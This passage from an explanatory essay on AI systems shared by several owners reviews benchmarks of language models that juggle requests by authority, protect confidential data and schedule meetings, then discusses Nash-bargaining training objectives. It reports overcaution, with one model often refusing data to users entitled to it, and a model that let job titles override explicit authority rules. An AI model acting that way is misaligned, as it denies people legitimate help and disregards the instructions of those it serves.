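Even with the right weights, a model has to keep track of who wants what. Yang and colleagues tested this in 26 language models with simulated office workers. In the first task, the model receives conflicting requests from people with different levels of authority, chooses which to follow and carries them out. In the second, it guards confidential data from people who may lie about their permissions, while answering those who have access. In the third, it schedules a meeting by asking people when they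 are free.

The table gives the scores of five models, out of 100.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Protecting data | Serving authorized users | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
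| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing but often failed to help people who had a right to the data. Other models protected data less reliably as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's protection score, for example, fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

Scheduling was the hardest task, and a follow-up with four models suggests this was because they had trouble collecting constraints from several people. When Yang and colleagues kept everyone's calendar the same but let a single organizer speak for the whole group, the models handled the constraints fairly well, and the success rate rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. The absolute scores are less certain because they also depend on the language model that plays the users. Replacing that model with a weaker one lowered the success rate by 3 to 28 points.

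In another variation, more relevant to owners, the researchers gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title and told the model to go by authority, not title. Three of the four models did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points. A model's assumptions about who is important can evidently interfere with explicit instructions. If a small company and a government had equal weights, it would be worth checking that the AI treated them equally.

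Software outside the model can enforce some of these rules. Fan and colleagues used ordinary code to check permissions and pass on the priorities, and gave each user a separate session with the model. Across four models, this raised the score for serving authorized users by 0.28 to 0.39 on a 0-to-1 scale and improved instruction-following accuracy by up to 48.9 percentage points.

All these tests measure compliance with explicit rules when the priorities are already settled. The scheduling task comes closest to a bargain among equals because it gives the participants equal weights, but the question is mainly whether a time is possible for everyone who has to attend. Nothing in the task corresponds to A giving up a tenth of the machine so that B can have more.

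### Training on Nash's product or for the worst-off

A developer could make the bargaining rule the training objective. A survey by Cai and colleagues lists several methods that do this for groups with conflicting preferences. One, by Zhong and colleagues, is based on Nash bargaining, and others try to protect the group that does worst. According to the survey, these methods improve fairness and reduce dominance, but their behaviour depends strongly on the welfare function the developer picks. The survey gives no scores that would let owners compare the methods.

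With fallbacks of 0 for A and B, maximizing the product of their gains is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms of those gains. Each training step would then weight an owner's utility by the inverse of that owner's current gain. If the AI started from an even split and jumped straight to the best split for those weights, it would overshoot the Nash point. Training moves in small steps and updates the weights after each one, so it settles at the Nash point. The owners therefore don't have to solve the bargaining problem beforehand, as long as they can measure their gains.

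Training for the worst-off owner raises whichever utility is lower. On the original scales this gives A 61.8%, the same as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. But if B's utility numbers were ten times as large, A would look like the worse-off company at almost every split and would get 99%. Unlike Nash's product, this objective requires the owners to normalize their utilities first.

(Many papers in the survey train towards a Nash *equilibrium*, which is a different idea. Two versions of a model compete for people's approval until neither can do better by changing. This produces a model that people prefer to any alternative at least half the time, so a majority can still get its way at a minority's expense.)

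Singh and colleagues built a model that gradually refines random noise into a pair of utilities, steering towards the Nash solution. Late in this process, a correction pushes the result above both fallbacks and towards a larger product of gains. On artificial negotiations with known frontiers, the model reached 99.45% of the Nash product, compared with 24% without the correction, and never left anyone below their fallback. But it needs both sides' fallbacks and priorities as inputs. Ordinary optimization software could find the Nash point from those inputs and the frontier, so the hard part for owners is still getting honest reports.

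No study described in this section had real owners bargain over the goals of their shared AI. The students only divided small sums. The office workers in Yang and colleagues' study had ranks but no stake in the result, and the owners of the 2018 frozen-lake agent were only sets of beliefs about the ice.

In a small first experiment, researchers could pay two people for different things that one agent does over an afternoon, let them negotiate its bargaining weights, and allow either to leave at any time with part of the computing budget. They could then see whether people divide capacity, money or something else equally, and whether both keep to the deal through the first hour in which one of them does badly.
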